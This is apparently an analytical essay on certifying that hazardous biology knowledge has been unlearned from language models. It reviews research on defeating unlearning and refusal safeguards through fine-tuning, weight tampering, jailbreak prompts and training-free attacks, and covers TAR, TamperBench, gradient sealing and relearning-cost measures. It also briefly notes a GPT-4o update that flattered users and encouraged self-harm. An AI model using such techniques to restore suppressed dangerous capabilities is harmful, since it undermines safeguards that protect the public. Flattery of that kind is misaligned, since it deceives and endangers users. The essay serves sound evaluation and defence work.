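RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and possibly a second, citing news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Break-ins are also getting easier to attempt. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, got into OpenAI in 2026. Breaking into a company falls far short of copying its best-guarded files, so this break-in is weak evidence about weight theft.

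So the premise is true of capable states and probably false of most criminals. A state that can steal a leading laboratory's weights may not need a chatbot's help with biology, but stolen weights can be passed on or published, and the developer can't monitor whoever then runs them. Running them is also cheap. RAND put the cost of running a frontier model in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

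The better reply is that a thief might take the original model instead of the unlearned one. A developer that has unlearned a capability may still have the original, and under the arrangement that Li and colleagues suggested, it would be running that model for vetted biologists. A thief who can reach the unlearned weights can perhaps reach the original ones too, and would then have no unlearning to undo. RAND warns that a less secure extra copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. A certifier who worries about theft should therefore ask where the original is and who can access it before testing how well the unlearned version resists fine-tuning. Resistance to tampering protects against theft only if the developer has deleted the original or guards it much more closely than the unlearned version.

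### Whether the weights are an acceptable secret

A secret that security relies on should be easy to replace after a leak. Hosted weights aren't easy to replace, but in practice they are easier to guard than that suggests.

One reason is that the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and copying a single terabyte at one megabyte per second would take more than eleven days. RAND therefore includes hardware limits on the rate of output among its measures for level 4. Some of its experts thought these limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

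The method of unlearning is much harder to hide than the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that the techniques behind AI models are spread across code, documents and people's heads. A conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal a technique, whereas a company can gather its weights on a few secured servers. This supports assuming that every attacker knows the method, while asking for evidence about the weights.

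A secret should also stay hidden from people who query the system, and RAND lists two attacks that work through queries. In model extraction, the attacker reconstructs the weights from the model's outputs. In distillation, the attacker trains another model on those outputs. The experts mostly agreed that they didn't know how feasible either attack was. Distillation is less of a worry for a certificate, because a copy trained on an unlearned model's answers learns mainly what those answers contain. If the answers don't reveal how to make a pathogen, training on them is a poor way to teach a copy to make one.

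A certificate can therefore treat hosted weights as secret only from attackers whom the host's security can stop. According to the reported ratings, those include most criminals and perhaps insiders, but not states.

### Customers who fine-tune

Customer fine-tuning is one of the ordinary uses of a public API that RAND expects developers to secure, and it can be dangerous with very little data. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 demonstration in which ten fine-tuning examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5, a hosted OpenAI model.

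A host could not reliably prevent this by screening customers' uploads for dangerous texts, because harmless texts can have the same effect. In one of their attacks, Che and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned versions of an open-weight Llama model on only 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers, with a single update of the weights. Against six of eight unlearning methods, that update raised the model's score on hazardous questions by more than 25 percentage points.

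The host has other defences. It sets the learning rate and the number of steps, and it can restrict customers to LoRA, which trains only a small correction to the weights, whereas this attack adjusted every weight. It can also unlearn the capability again after each customer's fine-tuning, as Li and colleagues proposed. Repeating the unlearning takes a few hundred batches of training per customer and might undo some of what the customer paid for. It also produces a model that no evaluator has seen, so the host would need to test every tuned model on the hazardous questions before serving it.

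A certifier can check all this by opening an account, uploading whatever the service accepts and examining the model's responses. This test is more accurate than one that assumes exposed weights, because a customer can't cancel a shift in the activations or choose which weights to prune. If the host doesn't sell fine-tuning, the second premise doesn't apply.

### Why nobody can try every prompt

The third premise starts from the number of possible prompts. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10¹⁰⁰ different twenty-token prompts. Che and colleagues note that such strings far outnumber the particles in the known universe.

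A good search needn't try them all. For image classifiers, evaluators could follow the gradient to the most damaging change in the pixels, and these automated attacks beat anything people found by hand. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, explain why this works badly for language models. Text changes a whole token at a time, so there is no smooth path to follow, and automated searches end up close to random. The best jailbreaks still came from people, who used role play, long conversations and persuasion, which are hard to express as a quantity to maximise.

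Even with plain questions, an evaluator who tests only one format can miss knowledge the model still has. Ye and colleagues found that gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the forgotten text less probable, cut the probability of the right answer by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions but by only 20% on multiple-choice questions about the same facts. The training had made answers such as "1947" less likely, but it hadn't targeted the letter beside "1947" in a list of options.

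### The argument for a safety margin

Che and colleagues propose that if evaluators can't find the worst prompt, they should test the model with a stronger attack than prompting, by changing its activations or its weights. This provides a safety margin, much as engineers design a building to hold several times the load they expect.

With the same budget, the best attack available to someone who can change the weights recovers at least as much as the best attack available to someone who can only send prompts. But an evaluator tries only a few attacks, and a poor fine-tuning attack could easily recover less than a very good prompt. So whether testing with tampering attacks gives a safety margin for a hosted model is a matter for experiment.

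### The experiment

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using hazardous biology papers as the forget set. They saved each method's model at eight points during training and added one published model, for a total of 65. They attacked all of them in eleven ways and measured the rise in accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions.

Five of the attacks were prompts. Two, GCG and AutoPrompt, use the model's gradients to choose tokens. BEAST searches for text to which the model assigns high probability, and PAIR uses another language model to write the prompt. The fifth was a hand-written introduction that presented the questions as an answer key checked by experts. The six tampering attacks were small changes to the token embeddings, small changes to the activations of one layer, pruning 15% of the weights, LoRA fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, LoRA fine-tuning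 on biology papers, and full fine-tuning on biology papers. Each prompt or perturbation had to work on every question, which made it hard for an attack to succeed by feeding the model particular answers.

They also needed a way to tell a model that had unlearned well from one that was merely broken. Their unlearning score is

$$S = \frac{[W(M) - W(M')] - [A(M) - A(M')]}{W(M) - W_{\text{chance}}}$$

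where *M* is the original model, *M*′ the unlearned one, *W* accuracy on the hazardous questions and *A* a weighted average of three tests of general ability. A perfect result scores 1 and an unchanged model scores 0. Representation rerouting, which trains the model to send hazardous text to unrelated activations, lowered *W* from 0.70 to 0.26 and *A* by only 0.01, so it scored (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or about 0.96.

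The table gives results for the best version of each method. The middle columns show the percentage of hazardous questions answered correctly, and the last column gives a score out of ten for the quality of long written answers.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
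| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

Tampering erased more than 30 points of apparent success from every unlearning method that left the model usable. Che and colleagues report that this took 16 training steps or fewer, although their list of settings includes some runs of up to 50. Only TAR, which trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, resisted tampering, but it left a model that could barely write.

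Tampering also took little compute. A fine-tuning attack needed 1 to 16 passes forward and back through the model, while GCG needed 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes to find its prompt.

### How reliable the margin was

The main evidence for a margin is that, on 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks.

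A harder test used an attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Only the co-authors who worked with the institute knew how the attack worked. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Five failures in 65 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3% to 17% if the models were independent, but nearly all of them are successive versions of eight models, so the real uncertainty is greater.

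Tampering attacks also helped predict how much the most successful prompt attack would recover. Che and colleagues estimated this by linear regression from the results of a few attacks on a model, holding out one unlearning method at a time to check the estimates. With four predictors, the correlation between estimate and result was *r* = 0.77 using prompt attacks alone and 0.83 when the four could include tampering, a modest improvement. Including tampering did not consistently improve predictions for the average prompt attack, probably because prompt attacks are similar and so predict one another well.

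The attacks that best predicted the success of prompts were mostly not the ones that recovered the most capability. Results from pruning, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, and small changes to embeddings or activations correlated with the success of prompts. Adversarial fine-tuning usually recovered more capability than prompts did, but its results correlated less closely with theirs. An evaluator would want the gentler attacks to judge which models are most vulnerable, and the harsher ones for a cautious estimate of how much capability could be recovered.

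Che and colleagues suggest that different attacks exploit related mechanisms, because three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in their success. A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that models saved early in unlearning have lost little, so no attack can restore much. That alone would make the attacks' success rise and fall together. Che and colleagues weighted the models by unlearning score, which reduces this effect but may not remove it. They also acknowledge that prompting and tampering may work differently inside the model. If so, a new kind of prompt could unexpectedly depart from this pattern.

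In a related experiment, Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine Llama models that developers had fine-tuned, eight of them to refuse harmful requests. They also included Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack. Fine-tuning attacks generally beat the single-turn prompts but did not generally beat Cascade. The safety margin from testing with fine-tuning attacks seems to cover prompts about as strong as those the evaluator already has, but to be less dependable against much stronger ones.

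It may not carry over to other questions either. Once Che and colleagues controlled for a model's ordinary WMDP score, the success of tampering on WMDP poorly predicted the model's results on the institute's own test of dangerous biological capabilities. All the models also came from one small Llama model released in 2024, and larger models may behave differently.

### The case for assuming only prompts

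Tampering recovered 40 points from the model with representation rerouting, while the best prompt recovered two. If the weights stay secret and those five attacks are a fair sample, users of that model would recover almost none of what unlearning had suppressed. A certifier who required it to withstand fine-tuning would still reject it, along with every other usable model in the table.

The comparison with buildings stops working here because engineers who add a margin apply more of the same load, whereas fine-tuning is a different kind of load. It is rather like testing a bridge by removing its bolts, where we would learn little from a collapse about how many lorries the bridge can carry.

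A strict rule could also do harm. The only method that withstood tampering ruined the model's writing, so developers who had to pass such a test would feel pressure to sell a worse product or give up on unlearning. Rando and colleagues call the threat models in unlearning research "overly strong" and trace them to the original ambition of keeping a capability from any adversary. They mainly object that this makes the problem very hard to solve or study, which doesn't show that the attackers are imaginary. But it is fair to ask why a host should have to meet that ambition when its users' safety may not require it. Even Deeb and Roger concede that safety may need less than true removal.

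Hosts also have defences outside the model. From level 3 upwards, RAND recommends that they monitor queries, block suspicious ones and limit how many requests each account can make. These measures could stop an attacker from running thousands of trial prompts against the live service. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the host bans an account after 20 suspicious attempts. An attacker would succeed about 18% of the time with one account and 87% with ten, so bans help only if new accounts are hard to get.

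Attackers can also search for a working prompt on an open-weight model and then use it once on the hosted one, since a prompt that works on one model sometimes works on another. But the host can block the prompt as soon as it notices it.

Rando and colleagues grant that these defences have clearly protected users, but point out that hosts tend to keep them secret and change them without notice, so outsiders can't test them properly or repeat earlier results. Filters and bans are also part of the service rather than the model, so they can make the service safe even if the model still has the capability. A developer with good monitoring may deserve a certificate for that monitoring, but it shouldn't be certified as having removed the capability.

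The weakest part of the case is its reliance on low prompt scores. The best prompt that Che and colleagues tried against RMU reached 34%, but Łucki and colleagues' redesigned search had reached 54% on another model with the same kind of unlearning. Che and colleagues' best prompt against ELM reached 38%, while Diamant and colleagues got 54% from another ELM model in a multi-turn conversation. The models and settings differ, so the gaps aren't exact, but they are large enough that a model called "safe as deployed" has often been shown to be safe only against the prompts that were tried.

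### The evaluator's access and the attacker's

The evaluator doesn't need to have the same access as the attacker, though both sides of this dispute tend to assume otherwise. A certificate can cover only attackers who send prompts, and the evaluator can still use the weights to find out what those attackers might achieve.

The most direct use of the weights is to search for prompts. GCG and AutoPrompt need gradients, which an ordinary user doesn't have, but they produce text that anyone can type. If the evaluator finds a prompt that works through the public interface with the host's filters switched on, the model has failed against a black-box attacker. This holds even if the evaluator needed the weights to find the prompt, since an attacker might find the same one by luck, patience or practice on a similar model.

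A change to the embeddings or the weights is different, because no user can make it. If such a change restores the capability, the model probably still contains the knowledge and is only blocked from revealing it to users. That is a reason to spend more time testing prompts, and to look for ones that get around the block. The evaluator also has reason to avoid the word "removed" in a certificate that covers only prompts, but not yet to refuse the certificate.

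A good result under tampering is more informative about a hosted model than a bad one. If the model still writes well and strong fine-tuning attacks recover little of the lost accuracy, an undiscovered prompt that recovers a great deal is much less likely, though Cascade shows that it is still possible. If fine-tuning recovers most of the lost accuracy, the evaluator learns much less, because this happened to every usable model in the table, including those from which prompts recovered almost nothing. An evaluator can guard against an unusually weak tampering attack by also running the best known prompts on both the altered and the unaltered model and recording the highest score.

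Each evaluator who can access the weights is another possible route for theft. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have that access, and some would limit it to the low tens. But evaluators can test fine-tuning attacks of a few steps without taking a copy of the weights, because these attacks are small enough to run on the developer's servers. An interface could accept the evaluator's data and test questions and return only scores. The evaluator would have to trust the developer to run the attacks on the model it actually serves, and would need to repeat them whenever the developer changed that model.

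## Open-weight models: no secret to rely on and no repair after release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a suitable computer can change them. Certifiers therefore no longer have to estimate, as they would for a hosted model, whether an attacker could steal the weights or change them through a fine-tuning service.

Releasing the weights also removes the defences around a hosted model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which introduces software for testing open models with their safeguards removed, notes that access rules can't apply to a model everyone already has. A developer can ship a filter with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can easily switch it off.

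One skilled person can attack an open-weight model and share the result with everybody else, so it is little comfort that most people who download a model have no wish to attack it and wouldn't know how. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Someone who couldn't do this themselves can often download one of the altered models.

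Release is also irreversible. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. If someone finds a flaw in that model, OpenAI can publish a corrected version but cannot change the copies people already have.

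A certificate for public weights has to cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, because an attacker can keep a copy of the weights and wait for better methods and cheaper computers. When a new attack appears against a hosted model, the host can withdraw the model and its certificate.

### A key that ships with the software

An army that loses its cipher machine can change the key. An unlearned model has no such key, but cryptographers have tried to protect a secret in a similar position. White-box cryptography is meant for software, such as a film player, that must decrypt data on a machine its user controls. The key is inside the program, which the user can inspect and watch as it runs.

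Chow, Eisen and colleagues (2002) proposed the first well-known white-box design for AES, the standard cipher, in *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation*. They turned the cipher, with one fixed key, into a network of lookup tables. Each table combines a small step of the calculation with part of the key, then scrambles the result in a random way that the next table undoes. Users can read all the tables, but working out the key from them is supposed to be too hard.

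Two years later, Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi extracted the key in about a billion (2³⁰) steps in *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation*. Trying every 128-bit key would take about 3.4 × 10³⁸ steps. Researchers later broke the best-known repairs too. In a public contest in 2017, designers submitted 94 programs with hidden AES keys, and attackers recovered every key. The program that resisted longest lasted 28 days.

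A developer who publishes an unlearned model is worse off than a film company that protects its films with white-box cryptography. The film company can send customers a new player with a new key and encrypt future films for it, which limits the damage from a break. The developer can't make a similar repair, because published weights keep working without any further support. Unlearning also has to stop the user from getting the forbidden answers at all, whereas white-box designers let the user run the decryption and try only to hide the key.

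Unlike a decryption program, which can't work without its key, a language model can work without knowing how to make a pathogen. The developer could in principle keep that knowledge out of the weights entirely, which is a far safer aim than hiding it there.

To keep a secret, the developer has to withhold something from users. Casper and colleagues describe three ways to do this: running some of the model's layers on the developer's server, locking the model to particular secure hardware, or releasing it in an encrypted form that accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted. They don't count any of these as an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model independently. The encrypted form is also impractical for now, since existing systems can handle only tens of millions of weights and even a small language model has billions.

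### Why prompting and reading are not enough

Tests that only send prompts or only read activations can refute a certificate for an open-weight model. But a low score on these tests can't support the certificate, because every attacker can do more than the tester did.

Che et al. and Łucki et al. both tested models that seemed to have lost nearly all their hazardous knowledge under the gentler tests but regained most of it after a little tampering. Anyone who downloaded such a model could prove its certificate wrong.

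### Training against simulated attackers

Some developers have tried to build models whose safeguards are hard to remove by changing the weights. The best-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They assume an attacker who can change the weights freely but has limited compute, such as enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. They exclude attackers who could spend a large fraction of the pretraining budget, because those attackers could train a model without safeguards.

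TAR starts from a model that has already unlearned the hazardous material by an ordinary method similar to RMU. It then repeats the following cycle 750 times:

1. Simulate attacks by fine-tuning the current model for 64 steps on various kinds of data.
2. Measure how far each attacked version has recovered the hazardous knowledge.
3. Work out an adjustment that would make the attacked versions do worse, and apply it to the model as it was before the attacks.
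4. In the same update, adjust the model to keep its performance on ordinary text.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and the two λs set how much each aim counts. An exact answer in the third step would require tracing the effect of every weight through all 64 steps of the attack. TAR takes a shortcut, calculating the adjustment at the attacked weights and applying it unchanged to the original ones.

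The choice of penalty 𝓛_TR made a large difference. Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded high entropy, which means that the attacked model spreads its probability widely over the possible next words. With this penalty, the model eventually held the simulated attacker back for all 64 steps. When they tried the more obvious choice of rewarding large prediction errors for the attacker, the model learned to raise those errors sharply for the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

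In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 26 fine-tuning attacks raised the TAR model's score on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 28.1% to 35.2% on average. The same attacks raised an RMU model's score from 31.2% to 64.9%, close to the undefended model's 70.5%. But TAR reduced accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%, and some attacks that used LoRA or unusual learning rates still succeeded against it.

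### Running the same attack again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, checked these claims on a TAR model that its developers had published. They kept the original threat model, reused the original code, and ran three of the original attacks five times each with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples.

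In the original results, two of these attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%. In the new tests, the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the undefended model. The original figures all fell within the range of the five runs, so the original measurements weren't wrong. But an attacker can try more than once, and an attack that works three times in ten will succeed at least once in five tries about 83% of the time.

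Qi and colleagues also examined why TAR stopped some attacks. The first few fine-tuning updates were enormous and probably damaged the model, which ruined the attack. Starting with smaller updates avoided this, and the attack then worked reliably. Much of TAR's apparent resistance therefore seems to have come from numerical instability, which anyone experienced in training models knows how to handle. Fine-tuning on the retain set, the harmless material the model was supposed to keep, also restored most of its score on hazardous knowledge, so that knowledge was still in the weights.

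Qi and colleagues recovered unlearned knowledge from an earlier version of the model without even fine-tuning it. The model scored about 25% on questions in the benchmark's standard format, but above 45% when they put the questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the full written answers. The later version no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

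Qi and colleagues found similar problems with RepNoise, a defence that scrambles a model's internal response to harmful requests. The original tests had always presented the training examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, the worst of five runs was about as harmful as the undefended model at two of the three learning rates. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples also restored much of the harmful behaviour.

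They also objected to how the original results were summarised. The first version of the TAR paper reported an average over 28 attacks, of which 20 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. LoRA fine-tuning defeated TAR, but only two of the 28 attacks used it. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two raise it to 65%. The average is under 28%, which looks like a success, but an attacker would use one of the two that work. A certificate of removal is a claim about the best available attack, so it should not rely on an average.

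That first version claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while the revised one claims hundreds. Casper and colleagues likewise report that independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. If a developer had published a powerful model in 2024 because of the first TAR results, it could have done nothing about the copies by the time the later tests came out.

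### TamperBench

Developers have mostly tested these defences with different attacks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights.

Two of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmless data, which shows the damage a well-meaning user might do by accident. Six fine-tune it on harmful data, in some cases translated into other languages or written in the style of known jailbreaks. The ninth alters the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing the weights. For each pair of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging result.

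The measure of harm was StrongREJECT, which scores a response to a harmful request from 0 to 1 according to whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. The measure of usefulness was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU general-knowledge test. An attack counted only if it lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth.

Every model reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Greater size didn't seem to help, since Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 in a smaller trial.

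Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already defended. Of the five, TAR lowered the worst-case harm score the most, by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. CRL, which trains the model to separate its representations of harmful and harmless requests, left MMLU-Pro unchanged. It made the model less likely to turn harmful after harmless fine-tuning, but lowered the worst-case harm score only from 0.88 to 0.87.

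Hossain and colleagues then tested seven defences themselves on three base models. TAR again had a slight effect, reducing average harm under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and not at all on the other two. With Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD, the harm score stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two models for which the paper gives this comparison. CTRL and T-Vaccine performed worst overall. They cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, about what guessing would achieve, and the average harm score after attack was still at least 0.70.

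One defence, Booster, did much better against a weaker attack limited to 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned it against that attack, it cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version of the defences they tuned this way still had a harm score of at least 0.82. Such a defence might keep a careless user from ruining a model's safeguards, but it wouldn't stop a deliberate attacker.

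TamperBench tested whether models would still refuse, not whether they lacked knowledge, so its results are not direct evidence about unlearning. A convincing answer to a dangerous question can also be wrong. The lesson about testing still applies to unlearning, since defences that had looked promising when their developers tested them mostly failed once someone else searched properly for settings that broke them.

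### Why a damaged model doesn't count

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could make a model highly resistant to tampering by overwriting its weights with random noise. The model would pass any test for dangerous knowledge, but it would be useless. So a low score for dangerous knowledge after an attack counts as a success only if the model can still do the work people want it for.

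General damage also makes it hard to tell whether the defence had any effect specific to dangerous capabilities, because a model that has become worse at everything will get fewer questions about viruses right. The developer could have got the same result more cheaply by releasing a smaller model. A fair test would compare the defended model with an undefended one that is equally good at ordinary tasks, and measure which is more dangerous after an attack. TAR would have trouble in that comparison because the published model lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score, and only 8 of the roughly 27 points lost came from answering in the wrong format. Che and colleagues had already found that a TAR model could barely write.

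Hossain and colleagues limit how much an attack may damage the model, because an attack can raise the harm score while badly damaging the model's other abilities. Without the limit, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, and a model in that state may give poor advice on weapons as well. But an attacker who only wants help with biology doesn't care if the model loses its knowledge of law and history, so a certifier should check what the attacked model can do in the dangerous field before dismissing the attack as too destructive.

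### Attacks that need no training

Developers built TAR and most competing defences to stop fine-tuning, and tested them mainly against it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM against two well-known methods that involve no further training. SEAM is a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities.

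Before the attacks, the defended models complied with fewer than 10% of harmful requests in most cases. Afterwards they complied with between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the test. TAR usually resisted the attacks better than SEAM. Both defences were used here to protect refusals, so the models had never unlearned the harmful knowledge and the attacks only had to elicit it.

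A certifier of open weights can't assume that attackers will use the method the defender prepared for. Someone with the weights will probably try the easiest attack first, which isn't always fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues also trained models against one of their own attacks, but this lowered attack success rates by only 10% to 20%.

### Gradient sealing

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method aimed at making a model hard to fine-tune on forbidden material. Fine-tuning changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would improve the model's answers. If the gradients on forbidden material are close to zero, training on it should achieve little.

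Their method uses the gates in a language model, units that control how much of a signal passes through. Let *u* be a gate's input and φ the function that turns it into the gate's output. The gradient for the weights feeding that gate is

$$c\,\varphi'(u)\,\mathbf{h}$$

where **h** is the signal coming into the layer and *c* depends on the rest of the network. For the usual choice of φ, the slope φ′(*u*) is 0.5 when *u* is zero but only about 0.012 in size when *u* is −6. Pushing *u* far enough below zero therefore shrinks the gradient about fortyfold.

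The developer first trains a disposable copy of the model on forbidden material and notes which gates become more active. The developer then trains the original model to keep those gates strongly negative on forbidden text, suppress forbidden answers, and preserve ordinary ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested a sealed Zephyr-7B against full fine-tuning by an attacker whose texts differed from the defender's. After 125 steps, the sealed model scored 34.1% on the biosecurity questions, compared with 65.4% for the undefended model. Plain RMU scored 34.8% in the same test, a difference of only about nine questions from the sealed model. Łucki and colleagues had already brought an RMU version of the same model back above 60% with ten examples or fewer, so an attack that can't undo RMU is probably too weak to show much about any defence.

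The method also failed in one of the cases it was designed for, in which the attacker teaches a model facts it has never seen, here taken from TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors. On Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model in the study, the attacker reached an extraction score of 92.9 out of 100 with the defence and 90.9 without it. The score fell to 45.1 only when the defender had trained on the exact facts the attacker would use, which a real developer can't expect to know. The seal is also partial. In a smaller model, it reduced the average slope of the chosen gates on forbidden text by about a quarter.

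### Minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, have stronger results. Like Sondej and colleagues, who developed RepSelect, they trace easy recovery to unlearning that mainly changes a few dominant directions, in this case those in which the model's activations vary most. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive that the share of the change an attacker reverses in direction *k* after *T* steps is approximately

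$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where σ_k² is how much the activations vary in that direction and *c* is a constant. Suppose an attacker has trained long enough to reverse 95% of the change in one direction. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same training would have reversed only about 3%.

Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training concentrates on the minor ones. They tested this method with Deeb and Roger's procedure, which fine-tunes the model on some of the forgotten facts and then asks the model about others. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 8B on biosecurity. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that disrupts the layers thought to store facts, and CIR is an earlier technique that filters the dominant directions out of the weight updates.

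| Method | MMLU | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 64.0 | – |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + minor components | 60.3 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + minor components | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

With the full combination, the attacked model scored close to chance on biosecurity. The method lowered MMLU by less than a point, so it avoided the damage that discredited TAR. On cybersecurity, the attacked model scored 31.6%, compared with 57.6% for the original. CIR accounts for most of the biosecurity result, since adding minor components to MLP Breaking alone lowered the attacked score by barely a point. The result also depended on how many directions the developer removed, and the score after the attack was 36.7% with two instead of eight.

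The tests also mainly cover one kind of attack. Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreaks and recovery by compression to later work. The experience with TAR suggests waiting for outsiders to try new seeds, gentler training and methods other than fine-tuning. A developer can wait for this before publishing the weights, while the model can still be changed.

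## Attackers who teach the capability again, and what it costs them

An attacker with an unlimited budget can train any capability into any model, if necessary by overwriting every weight to build a new model in the same architecture. No unlearning method can prevent this, so no capability could truthfully be certified as removed if the certificate had to hold against such an attacker. Tamirisa and colleagues excluded unlimited attackers from TAR's threat model for this reason.

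A certificate that covers relearning therefore needs a budget. It also needs a baseline, because the price of an attack alone doesn't show whether unlearning removed anything. If someone restores a capability for $5,000, they may have paid to uncover knowledge that was still in the weights, or to teach the model from scratch.

### A ratio of two costs

The obvious baseline is a never-trained model, which has the same design and the same training except that the developer left out the hazardous material. Let *C*(*M*, *s*) be the smallest budget with which any attack can raise model *M* to a score of *s* on a private test of the capability. The cost ratio is then

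$$R(s) = \frac{C(M_{\text{unlearned}},\, s)}{C(M_{\text{never-trained}},\, s)}$$

This ratio quantifies Google DeepMind's proposed standard for unlearning, which compares the same two costs. A ratio near 1 suggests that unlearning removed the capability, since the attacker gains almost nothing from the model having once had it, while a ratio near 0 suggests that unlearning only hid it.

The numbers in this table are invented:

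| Model | Cost of regaining the capability | Cost of teaching the never-trained baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a large chatbot | $400 | $20,000 | 0.02 |
| B, the same chatbot with a different unlearning method | $18,000 | $20,000 | 0.9 |
| C, a small scientific model | $50 | $50 | 1 |

The developer of A hid the capability, while the developers of B and C seem to have removed it. Yet the capability takes the fewest resources to restore in C. The ratio is evidence of what unlearning did to the weights, but only the first column matters to an attacker.

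Evaluators can't measure *C* exactly, because there may be an undiscovered attack that needs fewer resources. If they attack the unlearned model clumsily, they overestimate its *C* and therefore the ratio, which makes a hidden capability look removed. A clumsy attack on the baseline makes the ratio too low. Evaluators should therefore tune the attack equally hard on both models.

The baseline must also match the unlearned model in other respects. A model that had never seen any biology would take longer to teach than one that lacked only the dangerous part, so using it as the baseline would make the ratio too low. The ratio can exceed 1 if unlearning has damaged the model's ability to learn, or if the developer has trained it to resist fine-tuning.

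Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report the figures for a real ratio of this kind in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained small models, with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia, then fine-tuned each one on biology text until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on the whole encyclopedia. A model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed 13 million tokens. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well needed 92 million. Measured in data, RMU's ratio was therefore about 0.15 against the first baseline and 0.14 against the second.

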